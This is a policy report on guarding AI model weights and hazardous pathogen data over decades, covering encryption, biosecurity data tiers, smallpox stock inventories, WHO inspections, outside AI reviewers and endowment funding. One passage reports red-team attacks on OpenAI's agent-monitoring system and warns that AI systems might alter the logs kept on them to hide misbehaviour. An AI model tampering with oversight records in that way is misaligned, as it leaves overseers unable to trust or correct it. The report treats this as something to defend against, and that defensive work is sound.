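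A valid signature does not prove that the chip is still secure, because an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key can produce the same signature. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such chips, and OPAQUE acknowledges the problem. The company says it has run the full exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration runs as an ordinary program with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the standard's logic but not the AI chip's cryptographic proof, so a developer would have to test the actual machines separately.

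The broker can withdraw access by refusing to release the key again, but it cannot recover weights that someone copied while the model was running. Over decades of storage, the approved chips will become obsolete and the broker may close. A custodian that uses such a system should therefore keep another encrypted copy offline, with its own divided key, so that the model remains readable.

### Storing hazardous biological data

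Datasets need different rules because many scientists have good reasons to use them, and a dataset that nobody can open has little value. The Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in February 2026 therefore tighten access level by level. In the table, "eukaryotes" are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi.

| Level | Data covered | Main controls |
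|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data | None required |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, activity logs, limits on download volume |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity, hardware login keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
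| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use, work inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potentially pandemic human viruses that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural forms | Advance screening, full records of the data's origin and handling, facial recognition |

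Each level adds controls to those of the level below. The main change comes at BDL-3, where scientists no longer receive the data. They send their code to a trusted research environment, a closed computer system that runs the code on the data and releases only results that someone has checked. English researchers already study health records this way through a platform called OpenSAFELY. The SL3 rule that lets researchers use weights without reading them follows the same principle. Health platforms have not had to train large AI models, though, and a secure environment with enough chips for that would be expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay for one so that small laboratories can comply.

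The rules would apply to new data, whether the scientists collecting it have private funding or government grants. A lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple online tool. A local or regional committee would check the classification within a guaranteed time, and a new Pathogen Data Board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The government would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing then saves lives. If Congress did not act, the US National Institutes of Health could issue a first version of the rules for the research it funds.

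Open access speeds up research and lets other scientists check results. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that any restriction gives up some of these benefits. They cite the NIH's committees for human genetic data as a warning. Those committees can take months to decide, scientists have called some of their decisions arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Guaranteed deadlines and appeals would help, but only if the Board had enough staff to meet them.

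Vague definitions could also lead reviewers to restrict too much. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research rules for requiring scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated" to happen, yet they use the same phrase in their own tiers to define which data count as dangerous. They expect the Board to replace it with precise lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Until those lists exist, two committees could easily put the same dataset in different tiers.

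The scientific case for the tiers is also unsettled. It rests on the assumption that models need measurements of what a virus does, not just its genetic sequence. But some models already predict how well viruses will spread or survive from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the strictest controls will apply to the wrong data, since most known sequences are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues say they would then have to revise the framework.

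Controls on data are still attractive because it is too late to control many of the models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5 per cent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Anyone can download such a tool and train it further, as researchers did with Evo 2, so lack of the relevant data may be the last obstacle to misuse. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Better data controls could even help open science in one respect, because developers could publish more models if outsiders could not obtain the data needed to make them dangerous.

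### Keeping files secret and readable for decades

An encryption method can fail while the files it protects are still in custody. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Anyone who had stolen a DES-encrypted file in the 1980s and kept it could then have read it. Intelligence services are probably collecting encrypted material today in the hope of decrypting it later, and the cryptographic weaknesses found by Anthropic and OpenAI make that seem more worthwhile.

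Storage systems usually use two kinds of encryption, which may not fail together. A fast cipher such as AES encrypts the large file with a secret key. A second method, often RSA or elliptic curves, may protect that key when one machine sends it to another. Quantum computers threaten the second kind much more than the first. If only the second method fails, the custodian can switch to a new way of protecting the key without re-encrypting terabytes of data, provided nobody recorded the encrypted key in transit. If the cipher itself fails, the custodian has to decrypt and re-encrypt every copy. Shamir's method for dividing a key does not rely on a hard computational problem, so no future computer will help someone who holds only two of the three shares needed.

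Re-encryption protects only the copies that the custodian still controls. A thief who has to wait twenty years to read a model's weights gains almost nothing if others will match the model within a year. A dataset that nobody can reproduce for thirty years needs more protection. Its custodian should treat the theft of an encrypted copy as a serious breach, and could encrypt the data twice with unrelated ciphers so that a flaw in one would not expose it. The SL5 draft similarly calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on links between buildings.

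Storage media also wear out, and the drives that read them become obsolete. Hard disks often fail within a decade. Magnetic tape can last for thirty years in good conditions, but new drives may lose the ability to read it long before then. An eighth-generation drive for the LTO tape format, introduced in 2017, cannot read a fifth-generation tape from 2010. The custodian therefore has to copy the files onto new media every few years, even if the old tapes are in perfect condition.

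Even with an intact weights file, engineers can't run a model without the code that describes its structure, the table that turns text into numbers, and software that works on the chips available at the time. The custodian should store all of these with the weights, along with a set of test questions and the model's original answers. If a restored model gives matching answers, the stored parts still work together. To remain usable, a dataset needs a record of what each column means and how the scientists took the measurements.

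Regular checks greatly reduce the chance of losing every copy. Suppose each of two copies has a 2 per cent chance per year of becoming unreadable, and the custodian replaces a damaged copy whenever a check finds one. With yearly checks, the chance of losing both copies within thirty years is about 1.2 per cent. It rises to about 10 per cent with checks every ten years, and to 21 per cent if nobody checks until the end.

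Most of these checks do not require the key. A custodian can compare a short digital fingerprint of the encrypted file with the one recorded at the start, which reveals any damage without exposing the contents. Running the model is a more complete test, but it requires assembling the key holders and decrypting the weights, which creates an opportunity for theft. A sensible schedule would compare fingerprints every year and run the full test perhaps every five years, on machines with no network connection. The custodian could move to new media and renew the encryption at the same time. Staff would then have to destroy the old tapes, because any that remain are untracked copies protected only by the old encryption.

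## Keeping inventories and inspecting them

A custodian can destroy its old tapes only if it knows how many it has and where they are. It needs to keep an inventory, a list of every item in custody, and update it whenever an item moves, changes or ceases to exist.

### What the first count has to establish

Each entry should identify one item and give its contents, quantity, form and location, and the name of the person who answers for it. The entry also needs a history of where the item came from, who has used it, what they made from it and how they disposed of it. With those records anyone can work out what a store should contain:

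expected stock = opening stock + items received or made − items used up, sent away or destroyed

If a physical count differs from the recorded number, either something is missing or the records are wrong. But the recorded number depends on the first count. Suppose a laboratory has 100 vials but lists 97, because three are in a box that nobody opened. Later counts of the listed vials will still come to 97 if a thief takes the other three. Later checks can only find departures from the first count, so an outsider should test that count against independent evidence.

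In 1992, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said it had separated it in a single operation in 1990. The International Atomic Energy Agency analysed samples of plutonium and waste and concluded that there had been several operations, so inspectors knew, without having to find any hidden plutonium, that the declaration was incomplete.

Inventories also have to count the same unit each time. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine put the variola collection at CDC in Atlanta at about 450 samples. In November 2021, according to WHO (2022), CDC reported 360 "non-identical isolates" to WHO's advisory committee and said research had used up about 70 more. Those figures add up to about 430, which leaves a difference of 20. Duplicates or rounding may explain it, and nothing suggests that samples are missing, but nobody can reconcile totals that count different things. VECTOR, the Russian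 repository, had about 120 samples in 1999 and 120 strains in 2021. Confirming that these are the same 120 would take a list of individual vials, not just matching totals.

### The vials in Bethesda

On 1 July 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) told federal regulators that scientists had found vials labelled "variola", the virus that causes smallpox, on its campus in Bethesda, Maryland. The scientists worked in Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratories there and found the vials while preparing to move to the FDA's main campus. An unused part of a cold-storage room held 12 boxes containing 327 vials. Six were labelled variola, and others had the names of diseases such as dengue and Q fever. Someone had probably put the collection together between 1946 and 1964, which would make the vials at least 50 years old. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) grew live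 smallpox virus from two of the six variola vials.

The laboratory had belonged to NIH until 1972, when the FDA took it over along with the job of regulating vaccines and other biological products. Several groups used the cold room, and apparently none of them had to list everything in it. When WHO collected the world's smallpox stocks in the 1970s and 1980s, it relied on laboratories to declare what they had, so the forgotten vials in Bethesda went undeclared. The registration rules that the United States introduced later could also miss material that a laboratory had forgotten.

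The government then searched all its laboratories and found no more variola, according to WHO's summary of its advisory committee's meeting that October. During the search, however, NIH found an old bottle of the poison ricin and samples of several dangerous bacteria, including the one that causes plague, in places not registered to hold them. The search covered only government laboratories, and smallpox material can turn up elsewhere. The committee also heard that the National Museum in Prague had some on display. Tests confirmed that it was smallpox material, but its DNA had decayed so much that live virus was unlikely.

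Labels can also overstate the danger. In November 2021 a worker cleaning out a freezer at a vaccine research facility in Pennsylvania found vials marked "Smallpox". Medical Xpress' *CDC* (2021) reports that they contained only vaccinia, the related virus used in the vaccine. Staff who build an inventory by copying labels also copy the mistakes, so a careful first count includes testing a sample of the contents.

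In both American cases, people found the material by chance while clearing out a room or a freezer. A custodian could look for such material deliberately by emptying every store every few years and accounting for everything in it. Even specialists need to do this, since a UN weapons inspectorate once found forgotten packages of hazardous samples in its own office.

### The broken freezer in Atlanta

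One of CDC's two long-term storage freezers for variola failed in April 2021. Staff moved the samples to another freezer, repaired the broken one, and returned the samples on 2 August. The advisory committee's report on its November 2021 meeting, published by WHO in 2022, says that the move followed established protocols and that CDC informed WHO in writing.

This was an equipment fault, but CDC kept custody of its samples because its records showed throughout where they were and why they had moved. In Bethesda, the storage kept virus alive for half a century, but nobody knew it was there. The US Federal Select Agent Program inspected CDC's laboratory that August and had no specific recommendations.

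The repair may still have left the collection more exposed for a few months. In an annex to the report, Hutson, Smith and colleagues explain that CDC divides the collection between two freezers and leaves one largely untouched as a back-up. The report does not identify the freezer that took the displaced samples. If it was the other long-term freezer, a single fire could have destroyed both the collection and its back-up. An inventory should therefore flag any move that puts two copies in the same place, even if every item is still accounted for.

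CDC also told the committee that it had used live virus 28 times that year, 25 times for work on antibody treatments and three times for diagnostic tests. Figures like these let an outsider compare what scientists took out of the freezer with the projects WHO had approved.

### How WHO inspects the two repositories

In 2007, while its member states were debating whether to destroy the variola virus, the World Health Assembly passed a resolution requiring WHO to inspect both repositories every two years and publish the reports after removing sensitive scientific and security details. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, independent experts usually visit after the laboratory has shut down for annual maintenance and staff have decontaminated it, which lets the experts enter areas that are hard to reach while scientists are handling live virus.

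WHO (2018) gives a detailed account of one visit, to CDC from 8 to 12 May 2017. The inspectors spent one of the five days inspecting the laboratory, its machinery, the virus store and an isolation hospital for exposed staff. They spent the rest of the week reading manuals, logbooks and minutes and questioning CDC's staff. Only two of them could enter the long-term store. Two representatives of VECTOR came as observers but had to leave when the team discussed its findings. Their presence let each repository see that WHO was treating both equally.

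Because the laboratory was shut, the WHO inspectors saw nobody working with the virus. They partly made up for this by choosing archived security footage of a transfer of material and comparing it with the written procedure. They also examined the storage areas and logbooks, and praised CDC's new electronic inventory, which automatically records changes. The published report describes no vial-by-vial count, although it notes that US regulators verify the collection every year. The inspectors therefore mainly tested whether CDC had a reliable way of keeping count.

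The team grades what it finds. An "observation" is usually praise for good practice, such as the electronic inventory. A Priority 1 finding means an improvement is advisable, and one in 2017 concerned the separation of clean and dirty areas in the isolation hospital. A Priority 2 finding requires a timely remedy. CDC received this grade because trainers did not consistently sign training records and the maintenance programme omitted certain back-up filters. A Priority 3 finding requires immediate correction, and the team made none. CDC had 30 days to send WHO a plan for addressing the findings, and the next team would check any still open.

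This system lets the public follow a problem from one visit to the next without seeing a floor plan, but the reports come out slowly. WHO published the 2017 report eleven months after the visit. WHO (2024), its report on the May 2022 inspection of CDC, has a 2024 reference number, which suggests a delay of well over a year. A reader may learn of a weakness only when the next inspection is almost due.

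The arrangement is also less independent than the inspectors, because rules introduced by 2021 give CDC and VECTOR permanent representatives on the advisory committee that oversees the inspections. WHO accepts no responsibility for what happens at either site, and its 2017 report leaves safe storage entirely to CDC.

WHO's list of visits shows how closely it has kept to the two-year schedule.

| CDC visit | Months since the last | VECTOR visit | Months since the last |
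|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | – | November–December 2009 | – |
| May 2012 | 38 | October 2012 | 34 |
| May 2015 | 36 | December 2014 | 26 |
| May 2017 | 24 | October 2016 | 22 |
| May 2019 | 24 | January–February 2019 | 28 |
| May 2022 | 35 | October 2023 | 56 |
| May 2024 | 24 | November 2025 | 25 |
| April–May 2026 | 24 | | |

Eight of the 13 intervals were no longer than 28 months. The other five ranged from 34 to 56 months. The longest was at VECTOR, where two visits fell due but did not take place. WHO postponed inspections of both repositories because of the pandemic. It planned to visit VECTOR in December 2021, then moved the visit to 2022 so that inspectors would be available. It inspected CDC in May 2022 but did not inspect VECTOR until October 2023.

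WHO went 56 months between inspections of VECTOR. In September 2019, during that gap, a gas explosion during repair work started a fire there. Russian officials said that there was no dangerous material in the affected room, which may well be true, but WHO's inspectors did not return for four years. VECTOR also carried out vaccine research with live variola in 2021, before they returned.

### Inspection after the United States left WHO

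The American withdrawal from WHO tested whether inspections would continue without membership. Within a week of President Trump's withdrawal order in January 2025, the government told CDC to stop all collaboration with WHO. Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* quotes former CDC director Thomas Frieden warning that the United States had to belong to WHO to inspect the Russian laboratory. David Evans, the virologist who helped rebuild horsepox, had inspected CDC's variola area twice. He did not think leaving would necessarily make a leak more likely, but he valued the visits because they kept people talking and reduced suspicion of illicit work.

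When the US withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, CDC announced that the country would deal with WHO only as needed to complete its exit. WHO inspectors nevertheless visited Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May, almost exactly two years after the previous visit. According to WHO's summary of their report, they found nothing that needed immediate correction, identified areas for improvement and asked for a follow-up plan.

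The inspection went ahead because the US government let the inspectors in. WHO cannot enter a laboratory without the government's consent, and this was also true when the United States was a member. Membership gives a country reasons to cooperate, such as a say in the rules and information about the other repository, but Russia was a member throughout the 56 months without an inspection. The United States may have wanted a clean report from outsiders, particularly because other countries might suspect it of secret weapons work. It could refuse the next inspection, due in spring 2028.

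Consent also limits where inspectors can look. According to a US intelligence assessment, Russia probably keeps some smallpox virus hidden for military use. In Russia, WHO visits only VECTOR, the laboratory that the country has declared, so it could inspect on time for decades without learning anything about a hidden stock.

### What an inspector could check at an AI developer

An AI developer could keep the same kind of register for its model weights, with an entry for every copy. The register has to start on the first day of training to include the checkpoints. An inspector could test the first count against evidence produced for other reasons, as in North Korea. Cloud bills and records of chip use might reveal a large training run that doesn't correspond to any model in the register.

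| Record | What an inspector can confirm | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Every listed copy is where it should be | Whether there are unlisted copies |
| Hashes | A file is complete and unchanged | Whether an altered or re-encrypted copy exists |
| Access logs | Each recorded access had approval | Whether anyone got round the logging system |
| Deletion records | Listed copies have gone from listed devices | Whether someone copied them first |

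An inspector who records a file's hash, or digital fingerprint, at the first count can later confirm that the file is the same one. Custodians can also use the hash to detect damage. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a two-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes. The inspector should add a new random number to the calculation at each visit, because otherwise the custodian could keep the old answer and delete the file. To confirm that three sites each have a copy, inspectors can run the calculation at all three at once, on machines they have disconnected from the network.

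This test can prove that the custodian has at least three copies but not that it has only three. Searching the company's other computers for the same hash will find exact duplicates but miss a copy that someone has encrypted, split into pieces, trained a little further or compressed by rounding the weights. Any of these could be as dangerous as the original.

Access logs can provide evidence of how a hidden copy might have been made, but only if nobody can rewrite them afterwards. One safeguard is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it and to give the latest hash to an outsider every day. Anyone who then changes an old entry has to change all the later ones, and the new hashes will no longer match those the outsider holds.

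A log can still miss events that bypass the logging system. In 2026 an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*, and a METR employee had found others at Anthropic in March. METR also warned in October that AI systems might cover up their own misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect monitoring tools as critical security equipment. Unlike the virus that WHO's inspectors checked, an AI model might alter the records kept on it, so an inspector should try to defeat the logging as well as read the logs.

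Sampling finds repeated carelessness much more easily than a single theft. Suppose a log has 100,000 entries and an inspector checks 300 at random. If one access in a hundred lacked approval, the inspector would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unapproved access. If only one of the 100,000 was improper, the chance would be 0.3 per cent, and a thief may need only one access. A computer can solve this problem for recorded accesses by checking every entry against the list of approvals, but a thief who used a stolen credential would appear as an approved user.

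An inspector can use deletion records to work out how many copies should remain. If the register shows that staff made 40 copies and destroyed 31, the inspector can look for the other nine. This is better than relying on a company's assurance that it has deleted a model. But anyone who secretly duplicated a registered copy before it was destroyed would not have added the duplicate to the register.

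Inspectors cannot prove by counting files that nobody made another copy, because copying leaves the listed file in place and the inventory still matches. They would have to search everywhere a copy might be, including employees' homes and foreign servers, and no inspector can search all of those places.

An inspector can sometimes rule out the possibility that a complete copy of a model left over a network. Suppose a one-terabyte model has always been in a sealed network with a single outgoing connection, and nobody can compress it to less than 100 gigabytes without ruining it. If a tamper-resistant meter shows that only 60 gigabytes have ever left, no complete copy has gone out through that connection. This conclusion depends on the meter and the compression limit being right, and it does not rule out that someone carried a copy out of the building on a disk. The meter reading is still stronger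 evidence than any count of files, but a developer can collect it only by installing the meter before loading the weights.

WHO's two-year interval would be far too long for most models. If outsiders match a withheld model within six months, its developer could train it, lose it and see the loss stop mattering between two visits. Inspecting during a shutdown would also miss most of the danger, which arises while a model is running. AI custody inspectors would do better to work inside the company continuously, with occasional visits from a separate team that has not grown used to the place.

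### How much outside reviewers can see and publish

Anthropic has begun to allow something close to this. In October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Inspectors should still be able to count copies of a model without seeing its design, since they can hash a file without understanding its structure. The ban on customer data could matter more, because it might hide who had been using a model.

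In a separate METR assessment, published on 5 November, reviewers saw far more than the public did. The assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not custody, and ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, internal surveys and about 15 interviews, but in a few cases withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

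METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR passages that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could still describe its access, disclose that there were redactions and say whether a conclusion depended on them. Readers could therefore tell how much was missing, but they could not check the reasoning. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

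Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason, since a leaked technique can shorten the useful life of all the company's secrets. But the redactions also protect the company from scrutiny, and an outsider cannot tell how much was redacted for each purpose.

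Inspection reports can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. An inventory inspection should be easier to publish than a study of research methods, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from reading, for example, that all nine listed copies were present and that two deletions lacked a witness. The locations of the copies would have to stay secret, but WHO's grades show that an inspector can report how serious a fault is without explaining how to exploit it.

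Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers, and a company can stop inviting one it dislikes, just as a government can turn WHO's inspectors away. Reviewers can create security risks too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An inspector with a complete list of where a developer keeps its weights would be a more attractive target, so it would be safer to examine that list on the developer's premises and leave it there.

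METR does not accept payment from the companies it reviews, although they give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Donors fund its work and had committed about $71 million in the six months to August. That is ample for a few years of reviews, but someone would have to pay for inspections for as long as custody lasts.

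## Paying for custody over decades

A dataset that needs thirty years of protection will need money long after its first supporters have lost interest. Most of that money goes to staff, and very little to storage. According to chatbot estimates that Saad collected, storing three copies of a large model would cost less than $300 a year.

Keeping one guard on duty day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours after holidays, illness and training, so one post needs about five people, and requiring two guards at all times raises that to ten. At an assumed $100,000 each, including pensions and equipment, ten guards cost $1 million a year. Four engineers at $200,000 each, to look after keys, logs and repairs, add $800,000. Inspections and new storage media could easily use up the remaining $200,000 of a $2 million budget. This is a modest plan for one building,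 and a site that met the standard in the SL5 draft would cost much more.

Biological stocks need skilled upkeep as well. Staff have to test existing monkeypox virus stocks routinely for loss of viability and grow more when necessary, according to minutes from a February biosafety committee meeting (NIH, 2026).

### Why guard budgets are easy to cut

Bad guarding is hard to notice because most years pass without an escape anyway. Suppose a manager halves the $2 million budget, and this doubles the chance of escape from 0.5 to 1 per cent a year. The saving appears in the next set of accounts, and there is still a 96 per cent chance that nothing escapes in the next four years. By then the manager may have moved to another job with a reputation for efficiency. If an escape would cause $20 billion of harm, the cut adds $100 million a year to the expected harm, almost all of which would fall on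 people outside the institution.

An institution that cuts its checks also loses the evidence that could show the cut was a mistake. For example, a laboratory that stops counting its vials will report fewer discrepancies. Institutions can save money without dismissing anyone by not replacing staff who retire, but they then lose what those people knew about where the copies are and which alarms have never worked properly.

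### When the pay stopped

The Soviet Union protected its nuclear material with soldiers, closed cities and well-paid, closely watched staff. When it dissolved in December 1991, the new governments inherited the material without the money to protect it. By the mid-1990s, Russia's weapons laboratories were paying wages months late. Vladimir Nechai, who ran the laboratory at Snezhinsk in the Urals, took his own life in October 1996 after months of being unable to pay his staff. American officials who visited Russian sites in 1998 heard of guards who had left their posts to look for food, and of alarms that had stopped working because a site had not paid its electricity bill.

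In 1992, Kazakhstan's officials found a stock of highly enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk while working out what the Soviet authorities had left behind. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* reports that the plant was in a closed city and that even the local authorities had known little about the work there. The uranium came from an abandoned Soviet submarine project, according to documents posted by the National Security Archive (2014).

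The United States agreed to remove the uranium in a secret operation called Project Sapphire. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *After Action Report*, which the agency later declassified, describes three C-5 transport aircraft leaving for Kazakhstan on 8 and 9 October 1994. On 14 October, the team began repackaging about 2,200 kilograms of metal chunks, oxide pellets, fuel rods, contaminated graphite and production residues, much of which was not uranium. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives the weight of the uranium as 581 kilograms and the date of transfer as 21 November. It went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the plan was to dilute it to a grade unsuitable for weapons. Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Project Sapphire* (2014) says it was enough for 24 nuclear bombs.

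The money came from the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who proposed it. Congress created it in late 1991 and let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its own budget in the first year on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Western governments also paid scientists directly. The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994, gave former weapons researchers grants for civilian work so they would have less reason to sell what they knew.

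Semipalatinsk, the Soviet nuclear test site in eastern Kazakhstan, took far longer to secure. Soviet authorities had left plutonium in tunnels under Degelen Mountain, enough for a dozen or more weapons according to the Pulitzer Center. In the 1990s, the United States paid to plug the tunnel entrances. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited in 1998 and was stunned by the scavengers and the lack of security, according to CISAC's *One of the greatest nuclear nonproliferation stories never told*. Hecker (2023) recalls his Kazakh hosts telling him that they could do nothing about the digging and were not sure they had a legal right to stop it. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Kazakh scientists reported that scavengers, some with heavy mining equipment, had broken into the tunnels. The Pulitzer Center says they were after copper wiring and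 the rails that had once carried nuclear devices underground.

American, Russian and Kazakh teams finished securing the plutonium in October 2012. The Belfer Center's *New Report Reveals Details of U.S., Russian, Kazakh Collaboration* says the operation took 17 years and cost $150 million, or nearly $9 million a year. *Plutonium Mountain* (Harrell and Hoffman, 2013) was the first detailed account of it. The plugs installed in the 1990s were a reasonable way to save money if someone was going to watch them. Without guards, they held for only a few years, and the three governments had to pay for stronger barriers.

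Outside money rescued both sites, but under conditions an AI custodian could not count on. The United States paid because it thought terrorists or hostile states might get the material. The uranium also stayed at Ulba for about two years after its discovery, and the team that removed it could weigh what it collected. A similar check would not help with a model that a bankrupt developer had left unguarded for two years, because people could have copied it.

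Ulba later became an example of paying for custody in advance. The IAEA opened a reserve of low-enriched reactor fuel there in August 2017. The Nuclear Threat Initiative contributed $50 million to the project, and governments supplied the rest. Kazakhstan is responsible for security, while the agency owns and manages the fuel. According to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*, Kazakhstan has offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the plant as part of a peace deal between Iran and the United States.

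### The stand-down at Fort Detrick

Work at a secure facility can also stop for reasons other than money. The Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland, belongs to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, and studies Ebola and other viruses that require the highest level of containment. On 29 April 2025 the US health department halted all research there. An official told Fox News that one researcher had poked holes in another's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel. The department also placed the facility's director on leave, and the official said she had been slow to report the incident. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., later told senators that a contractor might have been exposed to Ebola and that the FBI was investigating, according to *Rep. McClain Delaney and Senator Van Hollen Lead Maryland Delegation Members*, from Rep.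 April McClain Delaney's office.

The facility's virus stocks seem to have stayed in place. Only essential staff could enter during the pause, as one would expect if the stocks still needed looking after. In February 2026 the NIH biosafety committee approved a project partly intended to manage existing stocks of the coronaviruses that cause MERS and COVID-19. Its June minutes (also NIH, 2026) mention Ebola-type viruses received in 2014 and influenza viruses that had been in the inventory for many years.

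The laboratory recovered slowly. In March 2026 the local broadcaster WFMD described it as largely inactive. In a letter that month, the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026) asked when the stand-down had officially ended and what had become of the 168 people who had worked there beforehand. By June the committee was approving new projects at the highest containment level, subject to a further government review, but some kinds of animal work were still impossible at the site.

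The cause was a safety failure, but the case matters for funding because a high-containment building is expensive to run even when it produces no research. Someone still has to maintain the air filters, freezers and locks. Meanwhile, the facility's parent agency, NIH, was changing its priorities. Kozlov (2026), in *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*, reports that almost 20 per cent of NIH's 2024 workforce of 21,000 had left or lost their jobs since January 2025. A custodian that has been idle for a year is poorly placed to defend its budget inside a shrinking agency with other priorities.

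### Where the money can come from

Governments usually pay for custody through appropriations that the legislature votes on each year. This works well for a state that lasts and stays interested, because nobody has to predict costs decades ahead, but any new budget can interrupt the work. *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (Roll Call, March 2020) reported that two Army laboratories were still waiting for about 71 per cent of their $104 million in Pentagon funding for the fiscal year, which was almost half over, because of concern about how they managed money. One of them, also at Fort Detrick but separate from the NIH facility, had been trying to recover from a July 2019 CDC order that stopped its work on the most dangerous pathogens. Inspectors had found that a researcher propped open a door that should have stayed shut while staff moved biohazardous waste. Withholding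 money may make managers more careful, but it is risky when the custodian needs the money for repairs.

Company revenue is easier to obtain at first, because a developer selling its models can pay guards without asking a legislature for money. But the payments end when the company does, and an average listed company has only an even chance of lasting about ten years. The developer must also divide its money between guarding old models and working on new ones, which bring in the sales.

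Under a surety bond, a bank or insurer promises to pay a fixed sum if the custodian does not carry out a specified duty, such as transferring or destroying an artefact. If the issuer charged 2 per cent a year, a $10 million bond would cost the custodian $200,000 annually. The $10 million payout could fund an orderly closure, but not decades of guards afterwards. The issuer may refuse to renew the bond once the custodian looks likely to fail, so the contract has to let the overseer claim the money before cover runs out.

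Insurance mostly pays after the harm is done. An insurer might require better security as a condition of cover, which would help, but the largest losses may be uninsurable. Anthropic warns investors about this in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, covering a catastrophic AI incident may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry.

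An endowment removes the need to ask for money every year. The founder pays in a single sum, a trustee invests it, and the custodian spends only the income. The weakness of this arrangement is that the sum must be large.

### How large an endowment has to be

If custody costs *C* a year and the fund earns a real return *r*, meaning its return after inflation, a fund that lasts indefinitely must contain

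*F* = *C* ÷ *r*

The United States uses this calculation for uranium mill tailings, the sandy waste left after a mill extracts uranium from ore. Under Criterion 10 of the NRC's rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a mill operator must pay at least $250,000 in 1978 dollars before its licence ends. The charge must be large enough that 1 per cent real interest covers the yearly cost of watching the site. The minimum charge therefore yields $2,500 a year. In today's money, the minimum is very roughly $1.25 million, which yields $12,500 a year.

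The payment would cover a yearly inspection and report. That is enough only because the rules also require operators to build disposal sites that need no continuing maintenance. The calculation assumes the payment earns interest, but when the federal government takes over a site, the money goes into the general treasury. It therefore earns none, and the inspections still depend on later budgets.

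A guarded AI repository costing $2 million a year would need a much larger fund. The table shows the amount required, in millions of dollars, for different periods and real returns. If the fund has to last only *n* years, it can spend its capital as well as its income, so the formula becomes *C* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)) ÷ *r*.

| Period | 1% return | 2% return | 3% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9.7 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
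| 30 years | 52 | 45 | 39 |
| 60 years | 90 | 70 | 55 |
| No end date | 200 | 100 | 67 |

The rate of return matters a great deal for a fund with no end date, though it hardly matters for one that lasts five years. To cover spending of $2 million a year indefinitely, a founder who expects a 3 per cent return can pay in $67 million instead of the $200 million needed at 1 per cent. If the smaller fund then earns only 1 per cent and spending doesn't change, the money will run out after about 41 years. The NRC's 1 per cent is cautious, which seems justified for something that must never go unguarded.

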